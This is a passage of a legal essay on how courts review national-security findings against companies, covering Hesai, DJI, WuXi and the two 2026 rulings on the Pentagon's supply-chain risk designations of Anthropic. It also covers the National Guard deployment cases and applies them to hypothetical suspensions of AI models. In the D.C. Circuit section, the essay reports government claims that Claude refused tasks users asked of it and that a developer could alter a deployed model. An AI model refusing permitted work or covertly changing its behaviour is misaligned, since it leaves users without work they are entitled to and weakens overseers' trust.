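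There are other reasons to be careful about applying *TikTok* to an emergency order. The 2020 prohibitions failed because the President lacked the power to impose them, which Congress fixed by passing a statute. Congress can legislate without giving a company a hearing, but an official who singles out one company usually has to give it one. ByteDance also had 270 days to sell or sue, long enough for two courts to rule before the deadline, while Anthropic had one afternoon.

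The Court did not use the classified material and said in a footnote that its decision rests on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, was "pleased" by this and wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns". He quoted the same 1959 passage that Henderson had used in *Ralls*, about letting a person show that the evidence is untrue. He thought there might be a way to give companies a similar opportunity when the evidence is classified, and suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules consider it.

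Gorsuch's remarks are not a holding, and no other justice joined them, but they are the closest thing to a Supreme Court warning about suspending a model based on a classified benchmark. The footnote leaves open whether secret evidence alone would be enough, because the public evidence was sufficient. A government that wanted to suspend a model solely on secret test results would therefore need a new ruling.

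Gorsuch also wrote that judging what a foreign adversary may do requires "large elements of prophecy". The phrase comes from the 1948 airline case that led the D.C. Circuit to refuse any review of the threat from the People's Mojahedin. Gorsuch was less deferential. He read the record, found that it supplied "compelling reason for concern" after years of study, and considered whether warnings or limits on data transfers would have worked instead. He admitted that two weeks was too little time to be certain.

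The law took effect on 19 January, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed its enforcement, even though the government had won in court.

### Hesai: notice before the listing

Hesai, based in Shanghai, makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances and help cars drive themselves. In January 2024 the Defense Department put it on a newer list of "Chinese military companies", under section 1260H of a 2021 defence statute. Companies on this list can't get contracts from the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, or certain grants and loans from the Department of Energy.

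Hesai sued in May. That summer, the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DOD Relief* cited a Financial Times report that government lawyers had concluded they could not win. On 15 October the Department removed Hesai from the list and immediately relisted it, citing several new grounds and more evidence. Hesai saw that material only after the decision was final.

The Department had found that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry. According to EVMagz, a trade publication, the evidence included the military uses of lidar and Hesai's cooperation with Chinese government agencies. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing in July 2025. MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025) quotes his view that Hesai would struggle to show that any unfairness had harmed it, because it had sent the Department two rebuttal letters in spring 2024.

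On 18 August 2026, Judge Garcia of the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling on due process grounds in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Reputational harm triggers a right to a hearing only if the government also takes away a legal right or shuts the company out of its trade, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". Garcia relied on a 1971 case in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding them to sell to a particular woman. The notices shamed her and also took away a right everyone else had. The Department had done the same to Hesai by calling it a military company and making it ineligible for certain contracts. Hesai didn't have to name a contract it wanted.

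The Department therefore owed Hesai the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before making the listing final. The Department's lawyers replied that a company with advance notice could hide its ties to the Chinese state. Garcia accepted that a specific showing of this risk might justify giving notice only after the listing, but found none for a publicly traded company that already knew the Department was watching it. The government also cited a 1974 case in which officials had seized a yacht without warning, but in that case a warning would have given the owner a chance to move the yacht out of reach.

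An agency that suspends an AI model would probably argue that strangers could misuse the model while the developer prepared its reply, rather than rely on the risk of evasion. Garcia's opinion does not address that argument, and it recognises that "exigent circumstances" can justify acting first. But it requires the government to explain the urgency for the particular company, which in an AI case would mean saying what attackers could do in the extra day or two.

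Garcia also refused to treat the lack of a hearing as harmless. When the government objected that Hesai had not said what evidence it would have submitted, Garcia replied that the court could not assume a response would have made no difference, particularly because the new listing had grounds that Hesai's earlier letters could not have addressed. Under this approach, a company has to show less than the Ninth Circuit required in *Al Haramain*, so the same procedural mistake may damage the government's case more in Washington, D.C., than in California.

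The victory changed little for Hesai in practice. The court left the 2024 listing in force while the Department supplied the missing procedure, and did not decide whether the evidence supported the listing. The Department had already listed Hesai again in June 2026, this time with published reasons.

Four days before *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar due process claim in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Because the drone maker DJI had argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade, it lost the argument about contracts that Hesai later won. The claim it did make was hard to believe because DJI led the market. The court upheld a finding that DJI received Chinese state assistance, but sent back the finding that it contributed to China's defence industry, because the Department had redacted all its reasons and the trial judge had supplied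 his own.

### Hearings and findings

Courts in these cases were more willing to order a hearing than to reject a security finding. Ralls and Hesai both won the right to reply, but neither court ruled that the government was wrong about the danger. TikTok challenged the government's prediction of danger and lost. In DJI's case, a news article about the benefits of a government programme was enough to support the finding that DJI received them.

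Ordering a hearing is easier for a judge than ruling on the substance. Garcia did not have to decide whether a sensor company helps the Chinese military, or read any secret reports about it. The government could also keep the listing while it corrected the procedure. American courts usually avoid constitutional questions if they can decide a case on other grounds, as Contreras did when he left Xiaomi's due process claim undecided. In *Hesai*, however, the judges ruled on the Constitution and did not decide the ordinary administrative claims. *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties* (Foretek, 2026) reports that at the March hearing they also pressed the government's lawyer on the basis for linking Hesai to the military.

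Xiaomi is no longer the only counterexample. On 7 August 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec as a Chinese military company. Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* reports that the Department had justified the listing in one sentence, which claimed that a Chinese state body indirectly owned WuXi and that the company had indirect ties to a defence agency and to the army. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that Boasberg found all three reasons factually deficient.

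In both cases, the Department made a claim about the company's current ownership or affiliations and offered very little evidence for it. A judge can check such a claim without predicting what China will do. Both were also early rulings by trial judges, who applied the ordinary standards of the Administrative Procedure Act. It seems fairer to say that courts will reject a security finding if it concerns a fact they can check and the government has little evidence for it. None of the courts here rejected a prediction, although with so few cases this may be partly luck.

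An agency can respond to a ruling like *Xiaomi* by writing a longer memo. The Defense Department did something similar with Hesai when it withdrew a listing that its lawyers reportedly expected to lose in court and replaced it with one that the trial judge upheld. Having to find more evidence may make officials more careful, or it may only teach them how much documentation a judge expects. It is hard to tell which under the sufficiency standard.

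An order against an AI model usually needs both a present fact and a prediction. A court could treat a claim that the model wrote working attack code much as Contreras treated Lei's award. After *TikTok*, though, the government's lawyers have good reason to put the prediction of misuse first. Lutnick's letter contained even fewer facts than the Xiaomi memo, but the export statute exempted it from the kind of review that Contreras applied.

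DJI also argued, as AI developers are likely to, that the Department had treated it unequally by not listing Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which held the same Chinese government status. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency has to explain unequal treatment only if it has already taken a position on the other companies, and that the Department did not have to investigate every similar firm before listing DJI. A developer that says "other models can do this too" could lose on the same ground if officials had never tested those models. The comparison would be more useful as evidence about the baseline. But because the government does test the leading models, it may already have taken a position on a competitor's model, and the developer could then ask it to explain any unequal treatment.

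## Two courts on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's finding that Anthropic was a risk to the military's supply chain. A judge in California threw out the finding in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it under a different statute in September. Hegseth's orders excluded Anthropic from military work but did not suspend its Claude models, which the public could still use. A court reviewing a suspension would also have to decide, as these courts did, how far to trust an official's account of what an AI system might do.

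### From a contract dispute to a security finding

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it for purposes including offensive cyber operations and intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

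On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, and called the decision "final".

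Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. He relied on two statutes that both use the phrase "supply chain risk" but define it differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
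| Hearing before the decision | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | The D.C. Circuit only |

Under both statutes, the official must also determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 3252 restricts court review when officials limit disclosure of their determination. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that this clause might restrict review only of the decision to withhold information. The clause did not stop the California court from reviewing the designation.

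Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It estimated that the orders would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the section 3252 case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, on 27 August 2026. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) She granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge can give only when there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. The government had filed its entire record on the public docket, so the case involved no secret evidence.

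The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote it on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by a different official, the Under Secretary for intelligence.

Michael's main warning was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. In sworn declarations, Anthropic's chief science officer and the head of its public-sector business answered that once a model is running on military systems, the company can't reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. They added that the model doesn't change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before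 anyone uses it.

The government offered no evidence against this. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but a second declaration a week later left it out. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

The remaining possibility was that Anthropic would hide a flaw in a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon decides which versions to install, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic differed only in that officials no longer trusted it. In his memo, Michael had attributed this loss of trust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

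Officials had also acted as if they did not fear the company. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military needed Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using it.

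The government had told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the Pentagon's contractual rights were. If so, signing a contract would not have removed the danger. That is inconsistent with treating Anthropic as dangerous without a contract and safe with one, a view an official could otherwise sincerely hold. A judge can notice this kind of inconsistency without knowing anything about AI, which makes it useful evidence in a technical case.

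### Retaliation, due process and the statute

Lin held that the orders were unlawful retaliation for speech. Under the First Amendment test she applied, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the orders. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without those statements, not merely that it could have.

The government argued that it would have excluded a company even if that company had refused its terms quietly. Lin did not accept this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon granted it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

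This test is much harder for the government to pass than sufficiency review. In the invented example of the nerve-agent report, the Secretary would have to prove that she would have suspended the model even if its developer had never criticised her. A report that could reasonably support the suspension would help her but would not be enough to prove that.

Lin also found a violation of due process, applying the *Mathews* balancing test and the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Hesai*, issued nine days earlier. She put most weight on the risk of error. The Pentagon had acted on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have corrected if officials had asked. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

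The government had not shown urgency that would excuse the lack of a hearing. Because the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model, Anthropic could not have harmed military systems while it wrote its reply. A model the public can already use, however, could cause harm during that time.

The constitutional claims also affected what evidence Lin could use. On the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, she treated Anthropic's technical declaration as background and said she was not using it to judge whether the Pentagon's decision was correct. The constitutional claims did not limit her in this way, so she could find that the supposed risk to deployed models was "entirely unfounded", which is close to a ruling under the accuracy standard. She could make that finding because the government did not contest the facts. If the government had filed a test report and Anthropic had disputed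 it, Lin probably could not have decided the point without a trial.

The designation also failed under the statute. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, and she found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning any. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The government admitted that his order to contractors to end all business with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

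Anthropic lost only its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Lin set the designation aside and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The D.C. Circuit had left Hesai's listing in force, but Lin explained that the errors in *Hesai* were only procedural. The Pentagon could still buy its AI from another supplier.

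### Pretext and the census case

Lin added that the Pentagon's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. The leading authority on pretext is the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York*. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question. But it sent the decision back to him because the record showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had then looked for an agency to request it. The Court said that agencies must give "genuine justifications" for important decisions and that judges should not accept contrived ones.

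In pretext review, a court therefore examines whether the finding was the reason for the decision, which neither the sufficiency standard nor the accuracy standard covers. Suppose the Secretary in the invented example decides to punish a developer for criticising her, then searches for a test report that would justify a suspension and finds a good one. The file supports her finding, and the finding may be true, but the order is pretextual. If she had instead honestly relied on a bad report, the order would be a mistake but not pretextual.

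Courts don't treat every official with a prior preference as dishonest. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a decision to end an immigration programme, although the administration had already wanted that outcome, because the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering it. Lin contrasted those six weeks with the one business day Michael took. The documents the government offered to support the designation all dated from after Hegseth's announcement, except for a contractor's report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks. The government had also changed its explanation during the lawsuit.

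A judge reviewing a real emergency should be careful with this reasoning. Officials who act within a day of learning about a danger will have a thin, hurried file, which is not a sign of bad faith. The order of events is better evidence of whether they acted in good faith than their speed. Hegseth announced the conclusion before his staff wrote the assessment, whereas officials had Amazon's warning about Fable 5 before Commerce issued its June order.

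Pretext review may also be unavailable for orders like the one in June. *Department of Commerce* was a case under the Administrative Procedure Act, and that Act's review provisions don't apply to actions under the export statute behind the June order. A developer could still claim retaliation, because that claim rests on the Constitution. But the developer would often need internal emails to prove retaliation, and Lin had some only because the parties had written to each other. She admitted the "very close" email under an exception that lets judges look beyond the administrative record when there are signs of bad faith.

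### "Ample support" in the D.C. Circuit

Lin had temporarily blocked the orders on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth.

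Katsas and Rao formed the majority on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. By its own account, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion. And a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. (Media reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.)

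None of this would show sabotage, so the result depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited it to acts with a bad motive. The majority gave it a neutral dictionary meaning, to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

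On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse a task has manipulated it. Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, but accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" (RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026)).

The broad definition also kept the Pentagon's biggest factual mistake, its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, from defeating the designation. The government had given up that claim, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling, explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Under that definition, a company that can change a model before delivery can "manipulate" it.

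Judges are supposed to rely only on the agency's own reasons, so a court has to be careful when it upholds a finding after its main factual basis has gone. The majority had some basis for doing so here, because Michael's memo also objected to Anthropic's contract terms and warned about changes in new versions. But he had given most space to interference during operations, and it is hard to know whether Hegseth would have found the lesser risk serious enough. In 2010 the same court sent back the designation of the People's Mojahedin, partly because it couldn't tell which evidence the Secretary of State had relied on.

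The review provision for these cases, 41 U.S.C. 1327, resembles the terrorist-designation statute, including its "substantial support" test, but gives the company 60 days instead of 30 to seek review in the D.C. Circuit.

Section 4713, however, requires the official to give a warning and make a finding about less intrusive measures, while the terrorism statute requires neither. These extra duties made little difference in September, when, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority quickly dismissed the argument about less intrusive measures.

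### Notice after the decision

Section 4713 normally requires notice before a designation, but an official can delay notice for an "urgent national security interest" and must then give it as soon as practicable. Hegseth had found such urgency, and the majority accepted his finding, pointing out that war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

Anthropic had objected that the Pentagon was keeping Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it. The two decisions are not quite contradictory, since replacing software takes time and an agency may want to start at once. But if the Pentagon could keep Claude that long, it is difficult to see what it gained by not waiting a week or two for Anthropic's reply.

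The majority held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then giving it a fair chance to object. Anthropic did object, and the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The majority concluded that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision, a phrase Anthropic's later petition quotes (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

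Five weeks before, a different panel of the same court had refused to assume that an earlier reply from Hesai would have been useless. The Pentagon's decision in June is only weak evidence that Anthropic's reply would also have failed in March, because Hegseth had already announced publicly that the decision was final. An official who has publicly committed himself has more to lose by changing his mind than one who hears the objections first. The later review also took three months, a long time for a developer to keep a suspended model offline.

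### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented over the meaning of the statute. She argued from its text and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert technology by deception, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. At the hearing, she had said that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

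She worried most about the effect on other suppliers. If enforcing a contractual limit counts as manipulation, a contractor must, in her words, "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

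The majority can answer from the statute's wording, because Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and wrote "any person" where section 3252 has "an adversary". But almost every supplier arranges or controls how its product works, so the majority's definition rules out very little by itself. The limits on the power then have to come from the other requirements, that the exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, and the majority did not apply those strictly.

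CCIA notes that the dissent dealt entirely with the definition, so Henderson did not address how much evidence the Pentagon needed. The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly states that she thought Anthropic met the definition. It also gives two citations for the opinion, 192 F.4th 537 and 147 F.4th 537. The second can't be right, because Lin's order cites volumes later than 147 for decisions from 2025.

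### Where the disagreement comes from

The two courts reached opposite results on the definition because they applied different statutes. If Katsas read section 4713 correctly and Lin read section 3252 correctly, a company that openly trains its model to refuse orders is a risk under the first but not the second. The majority distinguished the California ruling on this ground. On Henderson's reading, both designations should have failed.

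The records explain less of the difference between the two rulings. Both designations came from the same officials on the same day, and the two courts discussed several of the same events. Lin described a 2025 refusal that occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and said Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She described the dispute over the overseas operation as one unnamed executive's question to a software vendor, after which Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection. These events are almost no evidence of whether Anthropic would commit sabotage, but they are relevant to whether Claude might refuse a task, which was enough under the majority's definition.

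The two courts' statements about whether Anthropic could enforce usage restrictions by technical means are hard to reconcile. Lin listed as an undisputed fact that Anthropic could not enforce the Pentagon's usage policy this way. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both can be right if Lin meant models already in use and Katsas meant models Anthropic might train later.

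The Pentagon could have checked much of this by giving its version of Claude the military tasks it feared the model would refuse. It already tests each version on realistic scenarios before installing it. Under the sufficiency standard, the majority needed to decide only whether the worry was reasonable, so it could rule without any report of how Claude responded to those tasks. Katsas also held that national security assessments call for "more deference", which made such a test even less necessary.

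The two courts applied different statutes but the same First Amendment, so the statutes can't explain why they disagreed about retaliation. The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term. The best evidence for this is Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, which Anthropic could have met by accepting the term. The best evidence against it is the memo in which Michael gave the company's conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown.

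The courts may have differed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the President's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and a fear about weapons systems can't explain either ban. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, which fits that fear better. Also, once Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove it would have taken the same actions without that motive. The D.C. Circuit majority didn't make that finding, so the government never had to meet that burden there.

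Even so, the majority found no connection at all, which is a strong conclusion given the memo's complaints about bad publicity. Lin's reading seems to fit the memo better, although the Pentagon might well have excluded a supplier that refused without speaking publicly.

The September ruling would help the government less in a suspension case than its result suggests. A customer can usually refuse to buy a product for reasons that would not justify banning it. The majority's answer to the retaliation claim also depended on a contract term, and a developer selling to the public has not refused the government any such term. The ruling's deference to security assessments would carry over more easily. So would its approach to a finding that has lost its main factual basis, which would matter if officials were wrong about a jailbreak but could point to a smaller weakness in the same model.

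### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process decisions. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

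The petition was still pending on 20 November. Courts rarely grant such requests, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably take this case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the section 4713 designation stays in force, and contractors cannot use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

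In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After the August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted a further appeal. A National Law Review article written after the September ruling reported no further action in the California case, where Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation.

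## Presidential findings of emergency in court, 2025 and 2026

The orders against Anthropic came mainly from cabinet secretaries using export and procurement statutes. A president who wanted to take a model offline could instead declare an emergency and use one of the broad powers that Congress has attached to such declarations. His factual findings would be harder to attack, because the Supreme Court has held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so arbitrary-and-capricious review doesn't reach findings he makes personally. Challengers usually argue that he exceeded the power Congress gave him. The main recent cases concern protests, imports and a Venezuelan gang, so applying them to AI again requires analogy.

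### An oil field and a travel ban

In 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared that part of the East Texas oil field was in a state of insurrection and sent in the National Guard. The real trouble was a glut of oil, and the soldiers enforced limits on how much the wells could produce. Oil producers sued. The trial judges heard evidence and found that there had been no uprising and that the civil courts were open. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld the judges' injunction against the governor.

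The Court treated the governor's decision to call out troops as conclusive, but not everything he did with them. In a passage the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), it allowed the executive a "permitted range of honest judgment" in choosing measures, if he acted in good faith and the measures were "directly related" to ending the disorder. Under that approach, a court could accept that a jailbreak was an emergency and still examine whether cutting off a Canadian programmer was directly related to ending it.

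The Supreme Court deferred more to the President in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). By five votes to four, it upheld his restrictions on travel from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. The immigration statute let him exclude foreigners whenever he "finds" that their entry would harm American interests. The majority held that he had made that finding and declined to examine closely how persuasive his reasons were. On the claim of religious discrimination, it asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the stated security aim.

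The restrictions followed a review by several agencies, whose report the government had not published. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the report was only 17 pages long, and the majority answered that its page count revealed little about its substance. The Court therefore gave weight to a review whose results the challengers couldn't read. But the case was about the admission of foreigners, where judges have long been unusually deferential to the government, so an American developer would have a stronger claim to closer review.

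### Los Angeles

In June 2025 President Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles after protests against immigration raids. He relied on section 12406 of title 10, which lets a president call up a state's Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to carry out federal law. California sued, and a trial judge ordered him to return the troops to the governor's control. A week later, a panel of the Ninth Circuit suspended that order.

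The panel rejected the government's argument that no court could review the President's decision, because Congress had listed conditions for using the power and had not made the President the only judge of them. If the panel had considered only the statute's text, it might have reviewed his finding much like any other. But it felt bound by *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 case about a New York militiaman who refused to serve in the War of 1812. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the President's decision that an emergency existed was "conclusive upon all other persons".

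The panel chose a test that is less strict than ordinary review but still gives courts a role. A court may check that the President's decision reflects a "colorable assessment of the facts and law" (one with at least a plausible basis) within the "range of honest judgment" described in *Sterling*. A decision that was obviously absurd, made in bad faith or based on no evidence would fail. In *Sterling*, "range of honest judgment" referred to the measures taken in an emergency, and the panel extended it to whether the emergency existed.

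The government had plenty of evidence. According to its sworn declarations, protesters had pinned down federal officers with chunks of concrete, used large dumpsters as a battering ram against a garage gate, and trapped an officer in her car. A thrown object had shattered another officer's wrist. California itself mentioned Molotov cocktails in its filings. The panel held that minor interference with law enforcement would not be enough, but that the President didn't have to show that law enforcement had become impossible. It held that these events gave him a colorable basis for acting.

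The two sides largely agreed about what had happened, so the case shows little about how the test handles a disputed fact. The full court declined to rehear the case in October (Law & Crime, 2025). The invented report of 46 dangerous answers out of 50 would almost certainly satisfy the same test, since a judge who hadn't heard from a chemist would see nothing absurd in it.

### Portland

On 27 September 2025 the President announced on social media that he was sending troops to protect "War ravaged Portland". The next day Hegseth called up 200 members of the Oregon National Guard. Oregon and the city sued, and on 4 October Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, temporarily blocked the call-up. In her *Opinion and Order* (2025), she found that by late September the protests at the city's immigration building typically involved twenty people or fewer.

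Immergut accepted that she owed the President great deference, but wrote that this did not mean "ignoring the facts on the ground", as quoted by Law Dork. She held that his determination was "simply untethered to the facts". Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks Trump Oregon Plan as Guards Ordered to Illinois* (2025) reports that she relied on the limited size of the protests and the ability of local police to handle them.

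The government's evidence was stronger for the early summer. In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), two of three judges pointed out that protesters had gathered at the building since June and that damage and threats had forced officials to close it for more than three weeks. Portland police had made 25 arrests there in nine days. On 20 October the two judges suspended Immergut's order. They held that she had erred by discounting most of the events between June and September, by giving the President's posts too much weight, and by treating the arrival of extra federal officers as proof that the regular forces could cope. Judge Bridget Bade wrote that the facts supported the decision "even if the President may exaggerate the extent of the problem on social media", according to PBS's *U.S. appeals court says Trump can take command of Oregon National Guard*.

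Judge Susan Graber, who had written the *Al Haramain* opinion, dissented. She noted that protesters had not disrupted law enforcement once in the two weeks before the President's post, and that the government had not challenged Immergut's factual findings. *In the Supreme Court, whose facts count the most?* (Coyle, 2025) explains that appeals courts normally defer to a trial judge on the facts because she has weighed the evidence herself. In the Portland case, that practice was in tension with deference to the President.

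The judges disagreed mainly about which months counted, and less about what had happened. An AI case could easily depend on the same question. If testers break a model's filters in June and the developer replaces them in July, the June results would support an emergency declared in September, but the current results would not. Graber's approach seems better where the statute is written in the present tense, as section 12406 is, although recent trouble is some evidence that trouble will return.

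The full Ninth Circuit later vacated the October ruling, and in November Immergut made her ban permanent after a trial. She came close to applying the accuracy standard, because she heard evidence from both sides and decided for herself what had happened, though she still had to allow the President a range of judgment about it. In February the administration asked to drop its appeal (Wilson, *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal over Oregon National Guard*, 2026), and the court dismissed it on the 17th (Ninth Circuit, 2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that "facts mattered" (Oregon Department of Justice, *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Issues Statement on Dismissal of Federal Appeal*, 2026). The facts probably did matter, but by then the Supreme Court had given the administration a separate reason to expect defeat.

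### Chicago

That reason came from Illinois, where the President had called up 300 Guard members on 4 October. Most of this account of the evidence comes from Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), which criticises the trial judge. Federal officials had sworn that rioters blocked an immigration centre in the suburb of Broadview, slashed the tyres of government vehicles and injured more than 30 officers. The trial judge doubted their declarations. Two of the officials had described arrests without mentioning that grand juries had refused to indict three of those arrested. Both had also given similar evidence in another case, where a different judge found that officers had probably violated protesters' rights.

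Alito replied that nobody had shown the officials knew about the grand juries, and that Illinois had left much of the violence unrefuted. The omission seems a fair reason to read the declarations warily, but he is right that it doesn't disprove the reports of slashed tyres. NPR reported that two lower courts also rejected the administration's other ground, that the protests amounted to a rebellion or a danger of one.

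The Supreme Court ruled on a different question, the meaning of "regular forces" in the statute. It asked for new arguments about the phrase, which Illinois had earlier agreed meant civilian officers, and held on 23 December that it probably means the regular military. A president must therefore be unable to execute the laws with the military in one of the rare situations where the military could legally execute them. The government had not identified any law allowing the military to do so in Illinois, so the Court left the ban on deployment in place. It said it was not deciding whether courts can review a president's findings under this statute "or any other statute".

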